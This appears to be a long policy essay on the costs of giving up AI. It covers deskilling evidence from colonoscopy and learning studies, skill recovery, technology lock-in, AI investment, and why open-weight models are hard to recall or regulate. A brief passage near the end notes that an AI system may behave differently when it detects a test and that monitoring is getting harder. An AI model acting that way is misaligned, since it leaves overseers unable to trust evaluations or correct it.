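An organisation that gives up AI could lack people who can do the work unaided, for three reasons. Workers may get rusty at skills they no longer practise. Newcomers may never learn those skills, because AI does the tasks that earlier generations learned from. And the people who could teach the skills may retire or die.

Rustiness should be the easiest kind of skill loss to reverse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says the remedy is in principle just to restore the missing practice. It also calls rustiness the most visible kind of loss, because people start to fail assessments they used to pass. But the failure shows up only if somebody tests them without the AI, which employers may have little reason to do.

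### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most discussed evidence that AI can weaken experienced professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who were used to such a tool performed when it was off.

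Four Polish centres installed the tool in late 2021. As part of a trial, it then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

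Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%. That is higher than their rate without it in the same months but lower than their rate before they had it, although the second difference is small enough to be chance.

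Critics have focused on what else changed that winter. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Other changes are harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one.

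Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. This matters more because doctors may have hurried to see the extra patients, and a hurried doctor will miss more adenomas without having lost any skill.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with two other measures that did not clearly fall. Neither measure is strong evidence against such a loss. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a 20% drop, almost the same as the 21% drop in the main measure. But this number varies so much between patients that a drop of this size is harder to distinguish from chance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per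 examination, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a similar decline.

If the AI did cause the drop, lack of practice is a doubtful explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide alone. If so, the doctors might recover faster than if they had forgotten what to look for, but regular days without AI would be a less reliable remedy than they seem, because these doctors already had them.

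### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

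| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after the AI is removed. That would suggest dependence can be reversed, but the Norwegian study cannot confirm it. Nobody tested the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so they may have lost a skill and regained it, or never lost it.

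The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it very little. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement over the roughly year and a half between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, the detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) pointed out that doctors in the same study had found more large adenomas and invasive cancers without AI than with it, which might mean that the tool distracts them with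 trivial growths. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* answered that the cancers were few and mostly too large for AI to affect whether a doctor saw them, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. This dispute is about how well doctors work with AI and does not settle whether they get worse without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The later studies measured different things, so they do not refute the Polish result, but they weaken the case that using AI normally leads to a loss of skill.

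### Experiments on practice and persistence

Laboratory experiments can establish cause more firmly, because researchers decide at random who gets the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, some with a chatbot beside the questions, already loaded with the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

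The true gap is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who could not solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying from the chatbot. In the second experiment they screened everybody beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%, and the people who had used AI were again more likely to skip questions.

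In the second experiment, 61% of participants with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

These experiments are better evidence that people who used AI missed practice than that they lost ability. The people without AI had just worked through a dozen fraction problems, while many of the others had copied the answers. The sessions took about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Participants also received the same pay whatever they answered, so they lost no money by giving up.

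In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. The 124 participants in the analysis did some puzzles alone, then a set in which some of them could request help, then more alone. Each request revealed the correct place of one object and lowered the participant's score by a small fraction of a point. The session took about an hour.

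Every group improved. People with no access to AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute in the last set than in the first. The gain was 1.66 for those who could buy expensive AI help and 1.32 for those who could buy cheap help. The gap between 1.95 and 1.32 is only weak evidence of an effect, because a gap that large would arise by chance fairly often in a sample of this size. Wu and colleagues also found that time spent thinking before asking for help predicted improvement, while the number of requests did not. If that finding is confirmed, people could use AI a great deal and still learn, as long as they tried each problem first.

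*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises two longer studies with opposite results. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores among 211 people, and that most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to those who had asked the assistant to explain things. People who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had the assistant.

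None of these experiments tested whether people who had fallen behind could catch up by practicing without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also points out that no recent study can substitute for a delayed test of whether people can check an AI's answers, a skill they would need even if they never stopped using AI.

### Students who never learn the skill

The largest study of skills that people fail to learn in the first place covers 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in a county in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) combines 30 months of their school records with a survey that asked when each student started using AI. It then uses difference-in-differences, as economists did for the Italian programmers, to compare students who started using AI with those who never did.

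After six months of AI use, students' homework marks were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64. Over the same period, their scores in monthly exams taken without AI fell by 20%. Entrance exams test what students have learned over several years, and scores in these took about two years to fall by their full amount, which was 24% for high school and 18% for university. A school that looked only at homework would have seen an improvement throughout, and researchers who ran an experiment for one term would have missed much of the damage.

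About four in five AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that the AI had probably done it for them. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little. The estimates depend on students remembering when they started using AI, although teachers had told them to check the registration dates in their apps. Some teenagers might also have turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school, in which case the estimates would overstate AI's part in the decline.

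Students who had used AI for five months were about 25% behind in early 2023 but about 16% behind by June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers were learning to limit the damage. The researchers did not follow students who had stopped using AI, so the study can't show whether those students would have caught up.

### When the teachers retire

A student who falls behind at fractions can find a teacher in any town, but a hospital in 2050 may not be able to find someone to teach colonoscopy without AI. If 4% of a profession retires each year and none of their replacements learns to work without AI, 66% of the profession can still do so after ten years and 44% after twenty.

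This calculation is optimistic because it treats a newcomer as equally likely to retire as a veteran. Suppose instead that everyone works for exactly 25 years and that the profession has equal numbers at every stage of a career. It still loses 4% of its members each year, but for the first 25 years everyone who leaves is a veteran with the unaided skill. The share who have the skill is 60% after ten years, 20% after 20 and zero after 25. Both calculations assume that veterans keep the skill, although by the end some of them would have gone two decades without working unaided.

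The Polish doctors belong to the generation that learned before the tools existed, and many of them will probably retire in the next ten or fifteen years. Even after they retire, people could learn part of the skill from textbooks and recordings. AI itself may also be able to teach people to work without it, as the results for participants who asked for explanations in Contractor and Reyes's experiment suggest. But somebody would have to organise the teaching before switching the AI off.

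### Getting a skill back

The most detailed study of a workplace removing its automation predates chatbots. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company whose accountants had used specialised software for about a decade. The software calculated how assets such as equipment lost value over time and filled in the complicated tax forms related to them. In 2015 the company switched to a general accounting system, and the accountants had to do most of this work by hand.

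One accountant had known how to do the work before the software took it over, but had since lost the skill. Another had joined later and never learned it. When the company was choosing a new system, the accountants could not say which features it needed because they did not know everything the old one did. The company left out a function it considered nonessential. The accountants later noticed that the balance sheet did not add up and discovered that nobody had made a necessary adjustment for two years.

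The accountants recovered the lost skills by reading the regulations, working backwards from the old software's forms, solving problems together and writing manuals for the next person. The company sent them on courses and paid the maker of the old software for advice on the hardest cases. The account is based mainly on three interviews and does not measure how good the accountants became. It does show that people can relearn a forgotten skill, or learn one they never had, on the job, at least when outsiders still have the knowledge. If every company had used the same software and its maker had closed, the accountants would have had far fewer sources of help.

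Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and others, which found that automation leaves pilots' hand-flying largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If the same is true of other work, people who take over from an AI will still be able to carry out the steps but will be worse at judging which steps to take. Pilots can at least rehearse failures in a simulator without giving up the autopilot on real flights. The finding concerns how much skill pilots keep and gives little indication of how quickly retraining restores what they lose.

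The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, or finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. The gap had lasted less than twenty years, and many officers who had learned the method were still serving. Merchant marine cadets had never stopped learning it. The method was also fully written down, which is less true of how to spot a flat growth in a bowel. The Navy kept its satellite receivers and added celestial navigation as a backup, so the case is better evidence about preserving a skill than about giving up the tool that replaced it.

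### Skills that people gave up without loss

People have abandoned many skills and been better off. Most drivers, for example, no longer need to know how to start an engine with a crank. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, possibly in part because healthier people use more technology. The calculator studies are stronger evidence that handing over mental work doesn't always weaken the mind, but they took place in schools that still taught arithmetic.

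Keeping an old skill can also do harm, since patients may get a worse examination while a doctor practises without AI. In a review of 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If the tool is that much better and always available, insisting on unaided practice could do more harm than losing the skill. Budzyń and colleagues reply that some doctors in such trials may have done badly without AI because they had become used to having it, which would exaggerate the benefit. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

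In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen accepts that workers have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from a new technology. He sees a problem when they remain accountable for work they no longer understand and could not take over if the automation failed. Workers can also lose a tool that has not failed. The Finnish accountants trusted their software because it worked, and neither the tax office nor the auditors had complained about its reports, but the company still got rid of it.

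## The rising cost of giving up AI

The Finnish accountants needed courses and outside advice to do without software they had relied on for a decade. Giving it up after one year would probably have been much easier, because they would still have remembered how to do the work by hand. A technology becomes entrenched as skills, investment and institutions adjust to it, which makes it harder to give up. If AI becomes entrenched faster than its harms become visible, society may learn of a harm only after it has become too hard to stop.

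### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only after people have built it into products and daily life, when it is hard to remove.

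Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reports that he advised governments to keep several options open and to prefer technologies with low fixed costs. He distrusted projects such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle, which took a long time to build, came in large units, needed a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. AI data centres fit that description well. A monthly chatbot subscription does not, so its control cost to a business is low until staff and procedures have adjusted to the chatbot.

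He also identified a "hedging circle" in energy planning. To be safe, planners forecast high growth in demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity, and the forecast comes true. The same could happen with AI if companies build data centres to meet expected demand, then cut prices to fill them.

Critics of Collingridge think his division into early and late is too simple. Genus and Stirling explain that people keep reshaping a technology as it spreads, so there can be a long middle period when they know something about its effects and can still change the technology. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and argues that Collingridge's dilemma is not a true dilemma.

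The history of leaded petrol partly supports the critics. Yandell Henderson predicted a slow, insidious poisoning in 1925, only two years after sales began, so ignorance does not fully explain why governments failed to act. Collingridge was aware of this difficulty and listed the "Kehoe" problem as one obstacle, in which a few experts dominate a field of research, as Robert Kehoe did with lead. The cost of control also did not simply rise, because further cuts in lead became cheaper for refiners that had already invested in using less of it.

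### Why a worse technology can stay in use

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied how a technology becomes hard to displace by modelling people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Economists call this effect of adoption increasing returns. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges. A track width is more useful to a railway if the lines it connects to use the same one.

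Suppose half of all users get 10 units of benefit from technology A and 8 from technology B, and the other half get the reverse. Each adopter of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value for everyone who comes later. At first, people choose the one they naturally prefer. But they arrive in random order, so one technology, say B, will eventually be more than 20 adopters ahead. Its extra value then exceeds the 2-unit difference in taste, so even people who would naturally prefer A choose B, and B's lead can only grow.

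Arthur concluded that the winning technology is not necessarily the better one and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not displace it. In the example, a tax would have to exceed 8 units to bring A's natural users back when B is 100 adopters ahead, and 98 units when B is 1,000 ahead.

The best-known objection came from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who argued in the 1990s that there were few convincing cases of people stuck with a clearly worse technology. They found little good evidence that the standard QWERTY keyboard is inferior to the Dvorak keyboard. They also pointed out that the owner of a better product can make money by helping people switch to it. Early leads do not always last, either. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* mentions Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example of increasing returns, but Myspace had been the larger network first.

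This objection is strong for competition between AI companies. OpenAI's rivals have an incentive to help people leave ChatGPT, and a user can leave in minutes. The objection is weaker for dependence on AI in general, because hardly anyone would profit from persuading people to work without it. Increasing returns can also work in reverse for older ways of working. As fewer people do a job without AI, there are fewer courses, manuals and experienced colleagues to help those who still want to work that way.

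### How a short delay can rule out action

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why rising costs matter. A harm starts at zero and grows by 1 unit a year, and society gives up the technology once the visible harm exceeds the cost of reversal.

If the cost of giving up AI stays at 12 units, society acts in year 13, or in year 23 if the harm takes ten years to show. Ten more years of damage is serious, but the reversal still happens.

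Now suppose the cost starts at only 3 units and grows by 10% a year, so that after *t* years it is 3 × 1.1^*t*. In year 4 the harm is 4 and the cost is about 4.4, so society does nothing. In year 5 the harm is 5 and the cost is about 4.8, so reversal is worthwhile. It remains so until year 19. In year 20 the cost reaches 20.2 while the harm is only 20, and the gap widens every year after that. Even a short delay in seeing the harm makes a large difference:

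| Delay before the harm shows | Years in which society would act |
|---|---|
| None | 5 to 19 |
| Two years | 10 to 16 |
| Three years | Never |

When the cost of giving up AI was flat, a ten-year delay only postponed the reversal, but with the rising cost here, a three-year delay prevents it. The two-year case is also worse than it looks, because governments seldom act at the first opportunity, as the long wait for limits on leaded petrol showed.

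The result depends heavily on how fast the cost grows. If it grew by 5% a year instead of 10%, society could act between years 17 and 55 even with a ten-year delay. The rule also ignores future harm, and a government that took it into account would act sooner. The cost need not grow at a constant rate, either. It could level off once most people had adopted the technology, or fall if someone invented a good substitute.

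### The money behind lead, CFCs and AI

Lead and CFCs were minor ingredients in much larger industries. Drivers kept their cars and households kept their refrigerators, so the economic cost of a ban was the cost of changing an ingredient. Phillips Petroleum's upper estimate of the cost to refineries was $15 billion, or about $120 billion today, as prices have risen roughly eightfold since the early 1970s. DuPont spent far less on developing replacements for CFCs.

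AI involves far more money. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent $1.1 trillion since 2023, with another $745 billion expected in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of Phillips's upper figure in about two months. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that American investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of the economy.

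Companies have also promised to spend a great deal more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to $1.3 trillion in future leases, some for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies report these commitments in different ways, and some of the money is for things other than data centres. In August, Morgan Stanley calculated a similar total for a different group of seven companies, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). That total excludes another $770 billion in debts and leases already on the seven companies' balance sheets.

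These figures are a poor guide to how much society needs AI. Imagine a data centre that cost $10 billion to build and costs $1 billion a year to run. Its users get services worth $1.5 billion a year more than the best alternative. Closing it would cost society $0.5 billion a year, which is the $1.5 billion in lost benefits minus the $1 billion saved in running costs. The $10 billion doesn't count because it has been spent whether the data centre closes or not. But the owners and lenders would have a strong motive to oppose closure, because they are counting on future income to recover that money.

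Companies have promised money that they have not yet spent. Stopping now would save the steel, chips and electricity that unbuilt data centres would have used, but somebody would still have to settle the contracts. A little under half of Meta's commitments of more than $800 billion are for data centre leases that have not started. Servers also wear out. Companies usually write them off over about five or six years, so a company that stopped replacing them would lose most of its AI capacity long before a 30-year lease ran out. The United States got rid of much of its leaded petrol similarly, by waiting for old cars to leave the road.

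Stanciuc also cites a warning from Gartner, a research firm, that much of the AI spending may never pay off. If Gartner is right, investors will lose a lot of money on capacity that few people needed, but those losses would not make society dependent on AI.

### How much people need AI today

A quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's article, and the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. The overall figure may understate AI's economic importance, because a corner shop counts as much as a bank's head office. It may also overstate how much businesses depend on AI, because any use in any part of the business counts.

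Workers' own reports suggest that heavy use is still uncommon. In August 2026, Gallup found that 16% of American employees used AI at work daily and 32% used it at least a few times a week. Using a survey of 38,375 American adults, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Time at Work* that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. Only 9% said that it saved them eight hours a week or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If a regulator switched off every AI system tomorrow, most offices would probably manage, but some teams would lose a working day per person each week.

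In ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*, a McKinsey partner said that only 37% of organisations in the firm's 2026 survey reported any positive effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as the year before. Yet 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. One likely reason is that companies have added AI to existing jobs without reorganising around it, which would make AI easier to remove.

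Profit is an unreliable sign of dependence. If every firm in an industry adopts AI, competition may pass the savings on to customers, leaving no firm with higher profits than before. A firm that stopped using AI while its competitors kept using it could still go out of business. Similarly, most companies could not do without email, though few could say how much it adds to their profits.

Other results from the same survey suggest that entrenchment is under way. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that the share of organisations scaling up AI across the business rose from 38% to 44% in a year. Among large companies, the share scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40%. These percentages can't show how much the cost of giving up AI rises each year, but they make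 it hard to argue that the cost is staying the same.

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, and the industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) identifies Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These votes are good evidence that people can still stop AI projects they dislike, but weaker evidence that they could do without AI, because someone who votes against a local data centre can still use a chatbot that runs in another state.

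AI in late 2026 therefore looks much like the middle period Collingridge's critics describe. Researchers have begun to measure some of its effects, and most organisations could still stop using it without much trouble.

### What could replace AI

Manufacturers could replace lead and CFCs with other ingredients, but AI does so many jobs that no single thing could replace it. The main candidates are people, older software and AI systems with a narrower purpose.

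Most workplaces still have people available to do the work. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that American companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one job in every 800. That figure leaves out jobs that employers never filled, which matter more for the future supply of skilled people. More layoffs may also follow, since Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs thinks the wave is merely delayed.

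The survey by Lazer and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much extra work people would have to do without AI. If 9% of workers save at least eight hours a week, the average across all workers in the country is at least 43 minutes, or about 1.8% of a 40-hour week. The true total is higher because other workers save time too, unless people exaggerate their savings. An economy could supply that much extra labour if it had to. But the estimate assumes that people can still do the work unaided, and it would take them longer if they had lost skills. They would probably also do some tasks less well, such as finding adenomas.

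Older software could take over some of the rest. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup AI had reduced the time they spent searching and writing. They could do much of that work with an ordinary search engine and word processor, though more slowly. This will become harder if software makers build AI into existing products and stop supporting the versions without it.

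Narrower AI systems, each built for one job such as reading scans or translating documents, would keep many of the benefits while reducing reliance on a few general-purpose models. They might do little to prevent deskilling, though, because the tool in the Polish colonoscopy study was a narrow system. Replacing a chatbot with a dozen specialised systems could also create new problems, as the successors to CFCs did.

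The closest equivalent of unleaded petrol may be the same AI without the harmful feature. A tutor that gave only hints might protect students' skills, if the pattern in the fraction experiment holds more widely. But most people who used the chatbot in that experiment mainly wanted answers, so a company that sold a hints-only tutor could lose many customers to competitors unless governments restricted tutors that give answers, as they restricted leaded petrol.

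## Banning a substance and banning an AI system

A government that wanted to restrict AI tutors that give answers would first have to define them. Leaded petrol was easier to restrict because the United States could set a limit in grams of lead per gallon, and an inspector could check a sample from the pump. A chatbot may give a hint or a full solution depending on how a student words the question. An inspector would have to ask it many questions, and someone would have to decide how many full solutions to allow.

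CFC-11 has a fixed formula, with one atom of carbon, three of chlorine and one of fluorine. A factory has to make every tonne of it from raw materials, and the gas that escapes stays in the air for decades. Both facts helped scientists trace the illegal production in eastern China.

An AI model is mainly a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. Copying the file costs almost nothing and uses nothing up. TrustList's *Ergo* lists Ergo, a model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, at 626 gigabytes in its most compact form. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could download that in about 83 minutes, and the copy would work as well as the original.

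A ban on a particular model would also go out of date quickly. The French company Mistral released its Large 3 model on 2 December 2025 and deprecated it on 31 October 2026, advising customers to use Large 4 for new work. By contrast, the same lead additive was sold for almost a century.

Lawmakers tend to define AI by what people use it for, or by how much computing went into training it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. That rule applies to every new model, but checking compliance requires inspecting workplaces instead of testing a product.

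### Three senses of "adaptive"

Lead stayed the same however governments regulated it, while AI is adaptive in at least three senses. The most obvious is that the technology keeps improving. Amazon (2026) tested models on software tasks that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo, which anyone can download, solved 65.4%. GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI's previous generation, solved 55.3%, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 80.8%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent downloadable models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

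If a government withdrew the best closed model, a comparable one might therefore be free to download within a year. That could take longer for some kinds of work. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6.

Makers and users also adjust to rules. Italians looked for VPNs when they lost ChatGPT. Chinese AI companies may have obtained advanced American chips through subsidiaries abroad, a loophole the US Commerce Department has since tried to close, according to TBS News' *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*. This is just as common with chemicals, as the illegal CFC-11 showed.

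Finally, unlike a molecule, an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A company that offers a model only through its own website or app can end everyone's access by switching the model off. It gives up that power if it publishes the weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that anyone can then run the model outside the developer's services and adapt it to new uses. Mistral says that Large 4 has open weights. Amazon's Ergo does too, and *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can download it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and run it on their own hardware.

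If Amazon later wanted to withdraw Ergo, it could delete the files from Hugging Face, and Hugging Face could remove any copies that users uploaded again. Neither step would affect a copy on a hospital's server in another country. That copy can run without connecting to Amazon's servers, and the hospital can pass it on without telling anybody.

Mistral Large 3 shows how retiring a model differs from recalling it. Mistral no longer recommends the model, but it had published the weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*. That licence is irrevocable, so people who keep using the model are not breaking a contract. Mistral's July 2024 licence for the Large 2 weights was more restrictive, allowing only research and non-commercial use, as Willison notes in *Mistral Large 2*.

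A law could still achieve a good deal without removing every copy of a model, just as the bans on leaded petrol worked without covering small aircraft. Most banks, hospitals and large employers would delete a model if keeping it became a crime, because too many of their staff would know if they kept it. Old copies also lose their appeal as better models appear. But if a ban covered those newer models too, the old copies might be the best AI available, and people would have more reason to keep them.

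Open weights also affect dependence. Amazon says customers told it that open weights put them in control of their AI. An organisation with its own copy of a model is safer if a supplier raises prices or withdraws the model, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but it may still be unable to do its work without AI.

### China's exemption for published models

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent the misuse of AI that can write malicious software, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). The draft would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (Caixin, 2026). The model Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would be well below that limit.

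The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Developers who publish restricted technology in future would need a licence, but China's commerce ministry says in an interview that approval would be close to automatic (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). In the meantime, exporters have to register. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with state media.

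The ministry presents the exemption as a way to encourage international exchange, not as an admission that recall is impossible. Controls on files already stored around the world would have achieved little in any case. The United States made a similar choice in January 2025. Its rule on exporting model weights, since rescinded, exempted advanced open models because officials thought their benefits outweighed the threats, according to Caixin Global (2025).

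China's draft also lets people abroad use restricted models through websites and apps. This suits a government that wants to keep control of its technology, but it would not limit dependence, because an office in another country can come to rely on a model without having a copy.

### How computing thresholds age

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both laws place extra duties on the developers of models above the threshold, such as reporting serious incidents, but neither bans the models.

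A limit on the lead in a gallon of petrol means the same thing in every decade. A limit on training does not, because engineers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. If the computing required halves every *h* years, a model that takes *C* operations today will slip below a threshold *L* after

*h* × log₂(*C* / *L*) years.

Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given capability halves every year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, ten times the European threshold, a model below the threshold could match it in about 3.3 years. If the computation needed halved every eight months, this would take about 2.2 years.

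The European Commission has the power to keep lowering its threshold, but ten annual halvings would bring it from 10²⁵ operations down to about 10²². A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could perform that many in five weeks. A rule written for a handful of very large companies would then apply to any university department that could afford such a server.

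If the training-compute threshold stays where it is, developers of unremarkable models will cross it as chips get cheaper, and officials will spend their time on products that worry nobody. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds, and a limit on training does not count that computation.

Computing thresholds are poorly suited to regulating dependence, because lawmakers chose them to cover models that might do exceptional damage. If AI caused the Chinese students to fall behind by early 2023, models far weaker than today's were enough to cause this.

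China's commerce ministry plans to take technologies off its export list once they are no longer advanced, which is sensible for a government protecting a technological lead. A rule against deskilling would have to keep covering old models, because students can copy homework answers from them too.

### How regulators kept up with chemists

Chemical companies adapted too, and regulators responded by listing whole families of substances. When manufacturers moved from CFCs to HCFCs and then HFCs, governments brought those groups under the Montreal Protocol. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS at once, defining them by a particular arrangement of carbon and fluorine atoms. A company cannot avoid a rule like that by inventing another member of the family.

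Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 bans the supply of any substance that can affect the mind, with exemptions for alcohol, caffeine, medicines and a few others. Parliament passed it because sellers of "legal highs" had kept altering their molecules to stay ahead of the list of banned drugs. The Act defines a substance by what it does rather than by its chemical structure, and a law on AI tutors might have to take the same approach.

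Computing thresholds resemble these family listings because they apply to models that nobody has built yet. Both laws also allow for revision. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below its threshold, and California's technology department must every year recommend any updates to the state's definitions, starting by January 2027.

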